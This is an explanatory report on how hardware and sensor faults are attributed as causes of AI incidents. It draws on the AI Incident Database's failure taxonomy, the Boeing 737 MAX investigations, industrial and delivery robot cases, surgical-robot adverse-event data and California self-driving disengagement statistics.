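# Hardware and sensor failures as causes of AI incidents

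## What the "Hardware Failure" label means and how it is applied

AI systems that act in the physical world depend on parts that wear out and break. A self-driving car needs cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), as well as wiring, power supplies and processors. A factory robot needs sensors that track the position of its arm. When one of these parts fails and somebody gets hurt, investigators have to work out how much of the harm to attribute to the part and how much to the AI model, the rest of the software or the machine's overall design. The remedy depends on the answer, because replacing a bad batch of sensors achieves little if the machine will fail again the next time any sensor stops working.

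One public source of such cases is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports about them, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The standard for inclusion is deliberately low. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so the cause does not have to be proved. The editors work mainly from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which often leave out technical details.

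Every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date and the names of the alleged deployer and the harmed parties. Outside groups can add a taxonomy, meaning a set of labels for sorting incidents; under the terms in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, those groups and not the database answer for its content. The taxonomy that deals with technical causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor introduced it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, a paper for the SafeAI workshop of February 2023. It has three sets of labels:

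- Goals record what the system was for, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition".
- Methods and technologies record how its makers built it, such as "Transformer Neural Network".
- Technical failure causes record why it probably went wrong, such as "Concept Drift", where the world changes after training and the model's learned patterns stop holding.

"Hardware Failure" belongs to the last set. Only some incidents have GMF labels. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted them on 188 of some 750, about a quarter, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports still have only the core fields.

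### The missing definition

Pittaras and McGregor intended each label to have a name of one to three words and a description of up to 30 words giving annotators its exact meaning. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page has no such description for "Hardware Failure" or any other failure label. It defines only the fields that hold the labels. A "known" technical failure almost certainly contributes to the AI system's failure, and a "potential" one probably does. The official meaning of "Hardware Failure" is therefore unconfirmed. The best available reading, based on the label's name and the field definitions, is that the failure of a sensor or other physical part almost certainly contributed if the label is in the "known" field, and probably contributed if it is in the "potential" field.

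That reading claims less than it seems to. "Contributes" means the hardware was a cause, but not necessarily the main one. The field also covers only the system's failure, not how that failure led to someone's injury. Under the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), new taxonomies should have definitions clear enough to settle disputes over classification. GMF is older than the policy, and a two-word label alone would have trouble meeting that standard.

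Outside readers also cannot easily tell which incidents carry the label. The AI Incident Database's search tool can filter by taxonomy field, but the ordinary incident pages are less helpful. Three examples of plausible candidates for "Hardware Failure" are *Incident 242*, in which a factory robot killed a worker in India; *Incident 70*, in which ice covered the sensors of Volvo test cars; and *Incident 3*, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their pages list GMF among the applied taxonomies but do not show which failure label the annotators chose, so the label is unconfirmed for all three.

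### How annotators arrive at a cause

News reports nearly always reveal what a system was for, sometimes how it worked, and seldom why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor designed their procedure to follow that order, so that each answer narrows the search for the next. They illustrate it with a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

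1. Label the goal. The annotator reads the reports, marks the telling passages and picks the goal, here "Translation".
2. Retrieve similar incidents. A search for other translation failures brings up a case of gender bias in Google Translate and an offensive translation in a Chinese app.
3. Gather specialist knowledge. People who build translation systems know their usual designs and their usual weaknesses, such as languages with little training text.
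4. Infer the methods. One report mentioned neural networks, which supports a "Neural Network" label. The annotator then searches again, this time for incidents with the same method.
5. Infer the failure causes. The earlier cases and the specialist knowledge point to "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".
6. Justify and grade. For each label, at every stage, the annotator attaches the passage of text that supports it, writes a comment with the reasoning, and chooses "known" or "potential".

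The procedure relies on disciplined, educated guessing, as Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge. At the time of the paper, they and other expert annotators had labelled 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database. Of the annotations, 48.68% were "known" and 51.32% were "potential". Each labelled incident had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failure causes.

The even split probably overstates how sure the annotators were about failure causes. The averages imply about 304 annotations in total, about 49 of them goals. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If the annotators were sure of every goal, then about 61% of the labels for methods and failures were only "potential".

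The annotators' expertise also affects which causes they infer. The first annotators were PhD-level machine-learning and AI-safety researchers, and Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that the labelling reflects the standpoint of machine-learning engineers. People with that training will readily recognise a biased dataset but have less reason to know how a position sensor on a welding robot tends to fail. Annotators may also have tended to reuse existing labels, since an incident took 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels existed and 20 to 30 minutes when they had to create new ones.

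### A list without ranks

The GMF labels form a flat list that annotators can add to, and more than one label can apply to the same incident. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a system with "Distributional Bias" that nobody can diagnose because of a "Lack of Transparency" in the model. An incident can likewise be labeled both "Hardware Failure" and "Generalization Failure", the label for a model that performs poorly in conditions unlike its training data. The record doesn't show which failure came first or which mattered more. Incidents have nearly four failure causes on average, so most will have more than one label.

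Because annotators can add new labels over time, those who worked before a label existed could not have used it unless they thought to create it themselves. The absence of "Hardware Failure" from an incident is therefore poor evidence that the hardware was sound.

Chanda and Banerjee, in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (2022), sort AI failures into 28 factors under input, processing and output. Unlike GMF, their scheme sets an order, and they look for processing errors only after ruling out input errors. Sensors count as input, so a broken sensor would end the search early, even if better software would have caught the bad reading. GMF avoids that mistake by allowing several causes at once, but its users have to weigh them.

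### A death at Chakan

The database states the cause of Incident 242 with more certainty than the report it relies on. In February 2021, a robotic unit fell on a 44-year-old welder at a car-parts factory in Chakan, India, and he died of his injuries. The database's one-line description gives the cause as a "sensor snag". The only report behind it, an *Indian Express* article held as *Report 1775*, attributes the accident to a "possible snag in a sensor", citing a police complaint by the man's widow. She also alleged that the company had not taken adequate safety measures and that her husband had no helmet or other safety gear. Police registered a case against five members of staff, and both the police and the company began inquiries. A second press account, Sakshi Post's *Pune Welder Dies After Robot Crashes On Him At Chakan ASAL Plant*, relies on the same complaint and adds nothing about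 the sensor.

The public page does not show which failure causes the annotators chose for this case, so this is an illustration of how the GMF procedure would handle it. The goal is easy to identify because the robot was doing industrial assembly. A search for similar incidents would find another death at an Indian car-parts factory, in Manesar. According to Business Standard's *Worker killed by robotic arm at a Manesar factory*, the worker apparently moved too close to the robot while adjusting a metal sheet. That precedent suggests examining why a person could get within reach of a moving machine, rather than focusing on sensors.

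The methods are harder to label because the article on Chakan doesn't mention a camera, learning or a model of any kind. An annotator could do little more than mark something like "Conditional Logic" (fixed if-then rules) as "potential".

The annotator next labels the cause, and the phrase about the sensor is the obvious passage to attach to "Hardware Failure". This evidence cannot justify "known". Even "potential" is a stretch, because GMF reserves it for probable causes and the complaint describes this one only as possible. GMF has no grade for possible causes, so the annotator must either overstate the evidence slightly or leave it out. A good comment would record that the claim comes from one party to a dispute and that no inquiry had reported.

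The missing safety measures fit the GMF labels even less well, because GMF covers technical causes. Paeth and colleagues describe an ongoing tension between that focus and the many harms in the database that have other causes. A missing guard rail or helmet might contribute more to the harm than the sensor and still not appear in the labels.

The page for incident 242 does display machine-assigned labels from another taxonomy, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The entity behind the risk is labeled "AI" (the options are human, AI and other), and the risk itself is labeled "lack of capability or robustness". The Volvo and Boeing incidents have the same two labels. "AI" is defensible in all three cases if the sensors count as part of the AI system, but then the labels don't distinguish a broken part from a weak model or a bad design. A reader who took the labels at face value would conclude that an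 AI lacked capability at Chakan, where no report establishes that there was an AI model.

### Broken, or working and not good enough

Procter and Feiler (2018), adapting definitions from an engineering standard, distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a root cause, such as a cracked solder joint. An error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the true one, such as a sensor reading that is ten degrees off. A failure occurs when the product can no longer do its job. A fault may never lead to an error, and a well-designed system can keep working despite an error.

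Some failures occur even though no component is faulty. For example, a camera-based detector that cannot detect objects through fog may still meet its specification. This is called a functional insufficiency, and the car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and insufficiencies. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance falls short are covered by ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which also covers foreseeable misuse.

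ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, which include programming mistakes, so the line between the two standards does not separate hardware from software. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does separate them in its analysis of automated lane centering. It lists faulty controller hardware (overheating, bad memory, degradation over time) under one heading and an inadequate control algorithm under another. A third heading, for poor calibration, includes the case where a sensor ages and the software's model of that ageing is wrong. It would be hard to say whether the sensor or the software is at fault in that case.

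In 2026 the carmaker Geely recalled nearly 93,000 vehicles in China over lidar units with a damaged power chip. This is a clear hardware fault, but the AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Geely Recalls Nearly 93,000 Vehicles Over AI LiDAR Malfunction* (2026) classes the event as the malfunction of an AI system.

The Volvo incident is harder to classify. Near the Arctic Circle in Sweden, snow caked the radar sensors of self-driving XC90s and left them useless. A circuit cracked by the cold would be a fault, but a working radar blocked by snow is better described as an insufficiency, since Volvo's design had no adequate way to keep the sensor clear. Many reports don't contain enough detail to tell a fault from an insufficiency. One GMF annotation in the AI Incident Database quotes a news story about a Tesla on Autopilot whose sensors "apparently failed to detect" a bright yellow repair truck.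 The camera may have been broken, or the software may have misread a clear image.

Chanda and Banerjee put both kinds in one category, "hardware deployed for capturing an input is deficient", which covers wiring as well as a sensor's tolerance of dust, rain and poor light. GMF's "Hardware Failure" label could be applied just as broadly. It has no published definition, so one annotator might apply it to the iced-over Volvos and another might not.

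### Two questions for any attribution

A hardware fault counts as a cause of an incident only if the harm would not have happened had the part worked. Paeth and colleagues warn that this counterfactual may be impossible to settle, because the logs may never have recorded the right signals, or someone may have lost or destroyed them. Imagining a new part of the same model in place of the old one helps distinguish a failed part from a flawed design. A new radar would have iced over at the same spot in Sweden, so the problem there was the design. Geely's lidar would have kept running with a new power chip, which suggests that the original chip had failed.

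An incident should get the GMF label "Hardware Failure" and at least one other if a system designed to tolerate the fault would have avoided the harm. Such a system might compare several sensors, reject an impossible reading or stop safely when a signal disappears. In these cases, the fault started the accident and the design allowed it to continue. Critics have argued this about the 737 MAX, whose software acted on data from a single sensor.

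The second question needs restraint, because with hindsight an engineer can nearly always think of one more backup. The standard is the protection people could reasonably expect against that fault in that kind of machine, and it is high for a heavy robot working within reach of people. Even if investigators at Chakan had confirmed the sensor fault, they would still have had to explain why one faulty sensor was enough to bring the unit down on a man standing beside the line.

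## What investigations of single incidents show

Airliner crashes can give a fuller answer than the Chakan case because airliners carry flight recorders and governments investigate their crashes under shared international rules. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the AI Incident Database lists together as incident 3, each began with a false reading from a single sensor. Agencies from Indonesia, Ethiopia, the United States and France have examined how much the sensor and the rest of the aircraft each contributed.

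### The two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane, on each side of its nose. The vane measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall, and the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Boeing countered this with aerodynamic changes and a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

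MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It relied on one sensor and did not check the reading against the other sensor's.

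On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. Soon after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, but MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 more times in about six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

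A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same 20-degree error. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, disconnected the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches and flew on with the manual trim wheel. The false reading alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. Indonesian investigators concluded that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after that flight, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

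Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with both angle-of-attack sensors reading normally. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right stayed near 15. These figures come from the Ethiopian summary in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page by BEA, France's air-accident bureau. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew used the cutout switches, which blocked a third.

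The aircraft was now badly out of trim, and the first officer could not turn the manual wheel. Data from later in the flight show two brief movements of the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down a final time and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

No flight recorder channel showed when MCAS was active, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), so investigators inferred each activation from a pattern: autopilot off, flaps retracted, a nose-down command from the flight computer, and a stabiliser moving at 0.27 degrees per second. The pattern is distinctive, and neither the French nor the American agency disputes that MCAS caused the movements.

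### What broke the sensors

Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Lion Air's mechanics installed the sensor the day before the crash. The standard test after installation would have exposed the error, but investigators could not establish that anyone had performed it properly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out.

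The fault was therefore specific to that individual sensor, and human error caused it. A correctly calibrated sensor of the same model would not have triggered MCAS.

Investigators never agreed on what broke the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft. Its manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, ran wind-tunnel tests and modelled how the vane could break. It concluded that the only possible explanation was an impact, most likely with a bird, that tore off the vane and severed its heater wires. The BEA accepted this conclusion, and the NTSB considered a bird strike the more plausible explanation. The Ethiopian investigators rejected the bird-strike explanation and pointed to electronic glitches that the aircraft had had since its delivery in November 2018, FlightGlobal reported.

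Both explanations suited the people offering them. A bird strike clears Collins of making a bad sensor and Boeing of building a bad electrical system, and the NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was designed and built. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. But Ethiopia also had a reason not to blame Boeing. The day before the report came out, a US government bank finalised $281 million in loan guarantees so that Ethiopian Airlines could buy more MAX aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

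The evidence for a bird strike is stronger. Collins tested a specific way the vane could have broken, whereas the history of glitches shows only that something else might have gone wrong. Collins had an obvious stake in the result, but the BEA, which read out the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request, finds the tests convincing.

The dispute over whether a bird strike or an electrical defect caused the false reading affects the "Hardware Failure" label more than the remedy. A bird would have broken even a new vane, so the part would have been sound until the impact. An electrical defect would mean that this aircraft was faulty before takeoff. In both cases, MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

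### How much weight investigators gave to design

*Indonesia releases final report on Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash* (World of Aviation, 2019) lists the nine contributing factors that Indonesia's investigators identified. Five concern Boeing's design, its assumptions about pilots, and its manuals and training. Two concern the sensor's repair and installation, and the other two concern Lion Air's maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. These counts do not measure relative importance, because the investigators listed the factors in chronological order and declined to rank them. They also used a broad definition, counting any factor whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

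The Ethiopian report identifies the main cause as the repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued because of a false angle-of-attack reading. All ten of its contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, concern the aircraft's design or what Boeing did and did not tell airlines and pilots.

The BEA agrees with the Ethiopian bureau about MCAS but considers its account incomplete. It says the crew failed to carry out the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated. It adds that the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust when the aircraft was flying too fast. The NTSB also wanted a fuller analysis of the crew. Both agencies published their comments independently after the Ethiopian bureau left them out.

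Some of the crew's mistakes trace back to the same sensor. The false angle reading disrupted other systems besides MCAS, according to extracts from the Ethiopian analysis in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The captain's display marked the aircraft as dangerously slow even as the displayed speed increased. The autothrottle failed to reduce take-off thrust and gave no warning. The manual trim wheel would have needed about 40 turns, and investigators who tried it in a simulator found even one turn extremely difficult. The French criticism is still partly justified, because an overspeed warning sounded for more than two minutes and the crew never reduced thrust.

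Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and assessed how pilots coped. The NTSB found that they did not feed MCAS a false angle of attack, so the test pilots never faced the other effects of a bad sensor, such as conflicting speed and altitude readings and a control column that shook continuously to warn of a stall. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. On the three flights with a bad sensor, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and their responses differed from one another.

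The changes that regulators required before the MAX could fly again are the best evidence that the design mattered. Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS uses both sensors (FAA, 2020). MCAS now acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required an independent check after each sensor repair and a test of both sensors on every aircraft. The FAA had certified the original design and had its own reputation to protect, but it wrote openly in its review about the reliance on a single sensor.

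Even without hindsight, engineers could have thought of comparing the angle-of-attack sensors, because the aircraft already had two. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two disagreed, but because of an error, the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

Neither crash would have happened if the sensor readings had been correct, and a design that compared the two sensors would probably have prevented both. The label "Hardware Failure" is defensible for incident 3 only if the design is labelled as a cause too. It is easier to defend for the Lion Air crash, where the sensor was faulty before take-off.

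MCAS may not have involved AI. An annotator's note in the AI Incident Database calls it "unclear" whether MCAS relied on machine learning or on sophisticated rules. The NTSB describes a threshold and a five-second delay, which suggests rules. If so, the software responded to a false input as Boeing had designed it to. The database lists the Ethiopian crash as an unreviewed "variant" of the first crash, so the two crashes, which killed 346 people, count as one incident.

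### Broken parts, bad firmware and lost connections

Most incidents get no such inquiry, and the first explanation is often the only one. In January 2026 a Coco delivery robot on an Uber Eats job got stuck on railway tracks in Miami, and a train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, gives the cause as a "hardware failure" but doesn't identify the part that failed or who diagnosed it.

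Coco is the most likely source of the diagnosis, since the operator would normally hold the robot's logs. It would also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a broken part suggests a problem with one robot, while a navigation error would cast doubt on the whole fleet. Even if the diagnosis is right, an investigator would want to know whether the human "safety pilots" who monitor these robots had any way to move a stalled one or warn the railway.

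In July 2026 an error in the built-in software (firmware) of lidar sensors made by the Chinese company Hesai disrupted several US fleets of self-driving vehicles for more than 24 hours. This would look like a sensor failure to a fleet operator, but neither replacing the lidar nor adding identical ones would have helped, since the same firmware error could disable them all. A backup would need to be a different kind of sensor, or at least run different software.

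OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* is also AI-generated, and it focuses on what a hostile party could do with Chinese sensors. The US Department of Defense has blacklisted Hesai, so both the company and its critics have a stake in how people interpret the fault. The summary describes the fault as an error and offers no evidence of sabotage.

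Cruise's driverless cars repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco in 2022, allegedly because of a fault outside the vehicles. The AI Incident Database groups the stoppages under incident 253, *Cruise's Self-Driving Cars Allegedly Lost Connection to Their Server*. An eyewitness described as many as 20 cars standing at one junction for about two hours. The news site SFist counted at least three episodes in two months, including one that stopped almost 60 cars and another in which Cruise "lost touch with its entire fleet". Only this last description mentions a lost connection, so the entry's title may attribute too many of the stoppages to that cause.

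If the server was at fault, replacing parts in the cars would not have prevented the incident. The harm came from the cars stopping when they lost the signal, although stopping is usually a sensible way to tolerate such a fault. A better design would have let each car pull over by itself before stopping.

The Knightscope K5, a security robot, fell down four steps into a fountain at a Washington office complex in July 2017 (incident 68). The Register blamed the robot in its headline for failing to spot the stairs or the water. The Independent then reported that data from the robot's "black box" showed it had skidded on loose brick. That explanation suits Knightscope because it shifts attention from the robot's sensors to the building's paving. It still leaves a design problem, because a robot that patrols outdoors will meet loose bricks and should keep a safe distance from steps.

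Labels in the AI Incident Database can rest on little evidence. For the incident in which a robot fell into a fountain, the GMF annotation lists "Image Segmentation", a technique for dividing a picture into regions, as a potential technology. The supporting passage is a joke from a news story about the fall, and it does not mention cameras or software.

### Working cameras that cannot see

In October 2024 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately.

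Opening an investigation is not a finding of a defect, but NHTSA's framing of this one helps distinguish a failed part from a functional insufficiency. The same low sun would dazzle a new camera of the same model, so a crash in those conditions does not imply that a part had failed. The dazzled camera would be a functional insufficiency, like Volvo's snow-covered radar. The remedy might be another type of sensor, or software that detects when the cameras no longer have a usable view and slows the car in time. The label "Hardware Failure" would be misleading here unless investigators found a damaged camera.

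### Competing explanations for the Unitree robots

Two incidents in 2025 involved the H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. No one has published an investigation of either. At a festival in Tianjin, an H1 lurched at a spectator who had held out a hand. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* attributes this to "a programming or sensor error", without naming a source. That could mean a broken part or a software mistake, so it does not establish which caused the lurch.

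The other H1 thrashed during a test and knocked over the computer controlling it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* attributes this to badly tuned algorithms for rebalancing the robot. A rival explanation is that the robot was hanging from a tether, and its balance software kept correcting for a fall that the tether prevented. If that is right, the sensors may have been working properly.

These explanations assign responsibility to different people. A bad sensor would point to whoever made or maintained it, poor tuning to the programmers, and the tether to the team running the test. Unitree has a commercial interest in any explanation that limits the problem to one robot or one occasion, while outside commentators may have only a video as evidence. The robot's sensor readings and motor commands could help show which explanation is right, but Unitree or the robot's operator would have to release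 them. One design problem is clear without that data, because the engineers regained control only by shutting off the robot's power completely, according to the OECD summary.

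## What counts across many incidents show

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often faulty hardware causes AI incidents. The closest thing to one comes from self-driving tests in California, where companies blamed a hardware problem for about 9% of the disengagements they explained in 2022 and 2023. A disengagement happens when a test car hands control back to its human driver or the driver takes it, and very few end in a crash. Other counts draw on news stories, surgical-robot reports and vehicle recalls. Their results differ, largely because different people decide what to include.

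### Counts from the AI Incident Database

In July 2026, the GMF page of the AI Incident Database listed only the five most common labels in each field, and "Hardware Failure" was not among them. The listed "known" failures ranged from "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, to "Misinformation Generation Hazard", with 36. The listed "potential" failures ranged from "Limited Dataset", with 26, to "Underfitting", with 15. "Hardware Failure" therefore had at most 36 "known" and 15 "potential" incidents, and possibly far fewer.

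In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that 188 incidents had GMF labels. If annotators have added none since, the ceiling of 36 incidents is 19% of the labelled total, and any additions would make that percentage lower. Dividing by all 1,366 incidents in the database gives less than 3%, but that means counting every unlabelled incident as one in which the hardware worked.

Even an exact percentage would depend heavily on which incidents people submit. "Autonomous Driving" is the most common "known" goal on the GMF page, yet it accounts for only 37 incidents. The top five also include chatbots and content recommendation, which rely on few sensors. The mix is changing too. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify every incident in the database, shows that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Growth in these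 reports would lower hardware's share even if cars and robots broke down as often as before.

The tracker also shows a falling share of incidents due to "lack of capability or robustness" between 2021 and 2025. The Chakan, Volvo and Boeing incidents carry this label. The share of fraud and scams rose over the same years, so the fall doesn't show that machines have become sturdier.

A larger, hand-coded count has no category for hardware. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 874 incidents then in the database and sorted them into eight types of failure, which they took from interviews with 16 developers who build software on ready-made AI models. Two annotators worked independently and could give an incident more than one type. After two practice rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance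 agreement and 1 is perfect.

The most common type was "reliability and robustness of the model", with 440 incidents (50.3%). One typical case is a self-driving car that runs a red light or misidentifies an object. A car with a dead camera might do the same, and the annotators would have had no better category for it. The 440 may therefore include some hardware failures, but there is no way to tell how many. Only two of the 16 developers worked on safety-critical systems, so it is unsurprising that broken parts did not come up as a separate concern.

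### Surgical robots

Reports on medical devices describe broken parts in far more detail. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched MAUDE, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of suspected device problems. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures. Of these, 8,061 (75.9%) were classed as malfunctions, 1,391 (13.1%) as injuries and 144 (1.4%) as deaths. The rest were classed as another type or had no type listed.

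The table shows what went wrong and how many of the reports in each row were injury or death reports. One report can appear in several rows.

| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Injury reports | Death reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
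| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Other, including broken cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 1 |
| Any malfunction | 9,377 | 88.3% | 443 | 5 |

Only five of the study's death reports described a technical problem of any kind. Malfunction, injury and death are separate report types, so the 8,061 malfunctions do not explain the 144 deaths, and the data do not support The Register's headline, which began "Robot surgeons kill 144 patients". Even when a report mentions both a malfunction and an injury, the two may be unrelated, as when a cable snaps early in an operation and the patient later develops an infection.

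Alemzadeh and colleagues examined the causes given in death and injury reports from before 2013. Of 86 deaths, reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery, 12% to the patient's history and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. They gave no cause for the remaining 31%, and did not blame the device for any of the deaths. By contrast, 254 of the 410 injuries (62%) involved a malfunction.

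That is about twice the proportion in the full set, where 443 of 1,391 injury reports (32%) described one. The most likely reason is that the full set includes 2013, when the FDA received 938 injury reports while robotic surgery was getting heavy publicity.

A broken part can contribute to an injury without being the whole cause. In one reported operation, an electronic component failed and put the surgical robot into an error state from which it could not recover. The team was not adequately trained for this, and the surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The procedure ran very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that surgeons pump in to make room to work, and an injury followed.

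Many system errors occur when the robot's safety mechanisms work as intended, stopping the machine when it detects a problem it cannot fix. This often interrupts the operation. In 62% of these reports, the surgeons switched to a non-robotic method.

Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and surgeons' mistakes are less likely than device problems to reach MAUDE. The database therefore probably overstates hardware's share of problems in robotic surgery. It also misses many malfunctions. Reported malfunctions came to 0.46% of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%. The main manufacturer also changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and reports of broken instruments then jumped.

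Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 MAUDE reports on da Vinci robots from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. Per 100,000 operations, there were 420.1 reports, including 55.2 reports of injuries and 3.1 reports of deaths. The rate of reported injuries was about 30 times higher for the da Vinci SP than for the X and Xi models. That could reflect the device, the kinds of operation surgeons use it for or closer scrutiny of that model. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients forward to investigate the difference.

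The AI Incident Database files the entire earlier study as a single entry, *Incident 5*. An annotator noted "No evidence that robots used AI", since surgeons guide the instruments, but the machine-assigned label lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk. The surgical reports are good evidence of how complicated robots break, but they don't show how often hardware causes AI incidents.

### Disengagements in California

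California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year and describe the causes. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues made an early attempt to sort these disengagements by cause in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). The 144 cars they studied drove about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The researchers identified the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and control the car as the primary cause of 64% of disengagements. Hardware, conventional software and all other causes together account for at most 36%.

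In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a 2024 study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm counted hardware and software issues separately. Excluding reports with no known cause, they attributed 618 of 8,151 disengagements in 2022 (7.6%) to hardware issues, and 693 of 6,466 in 2023 (10.7%). Over the two years, hardware accounted for 9% of these disengagements and software for 6%. The most common cause, at 24%, was a wrong prediction of what other road users would do.

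The 9% figure depends on what companies chose to write. California gave them no list of causes, and only about 4% of the reports had distinct wording, so one stock phrase could determine how hundreds of disengagements were classified. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Each company also decided which disengagements to report. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out cases where the outcome would have been harmless.

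The "system" category, which includes hardware and software issues, doubled from 12% to 24% of known causes between the two years. Motional's reports rose from 135 to 593, and at least 90% of them fell into that category each year. By those figures, Motional accounts for roughly 70% of the category's growth, so the increase is weak evidence that self-driving hardware in general became less reliable.

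Drivers, not the cars, started 86% of the disengagements, often out of caution. A driver who sees the car drift may not know that a sensor has failed, and the description will then mention only the drift. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories mostly describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes. They also count "sensor issue" under perception instead of hardware, though this makes little difference because there were only 35 such reports in 2022.

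Two earlier studies that Khan and colleagues summarise seem to give hardware a larger role, but both count it together with software. One attributed 26% of 5,731 disengagements between 2014 and 2018 to hardware and software combined, after excluding about 147,000 reports from two companies because their descriptions varied too little. The other, covering 2021, attributed 14% to faults of any kind and 69% to insufficiencies. The equivalent combined figure for 2022 and 2023 is about 15%. All three figures are compatible with hardware being a minority cause, but they depend too much on each study's method to show a trend.

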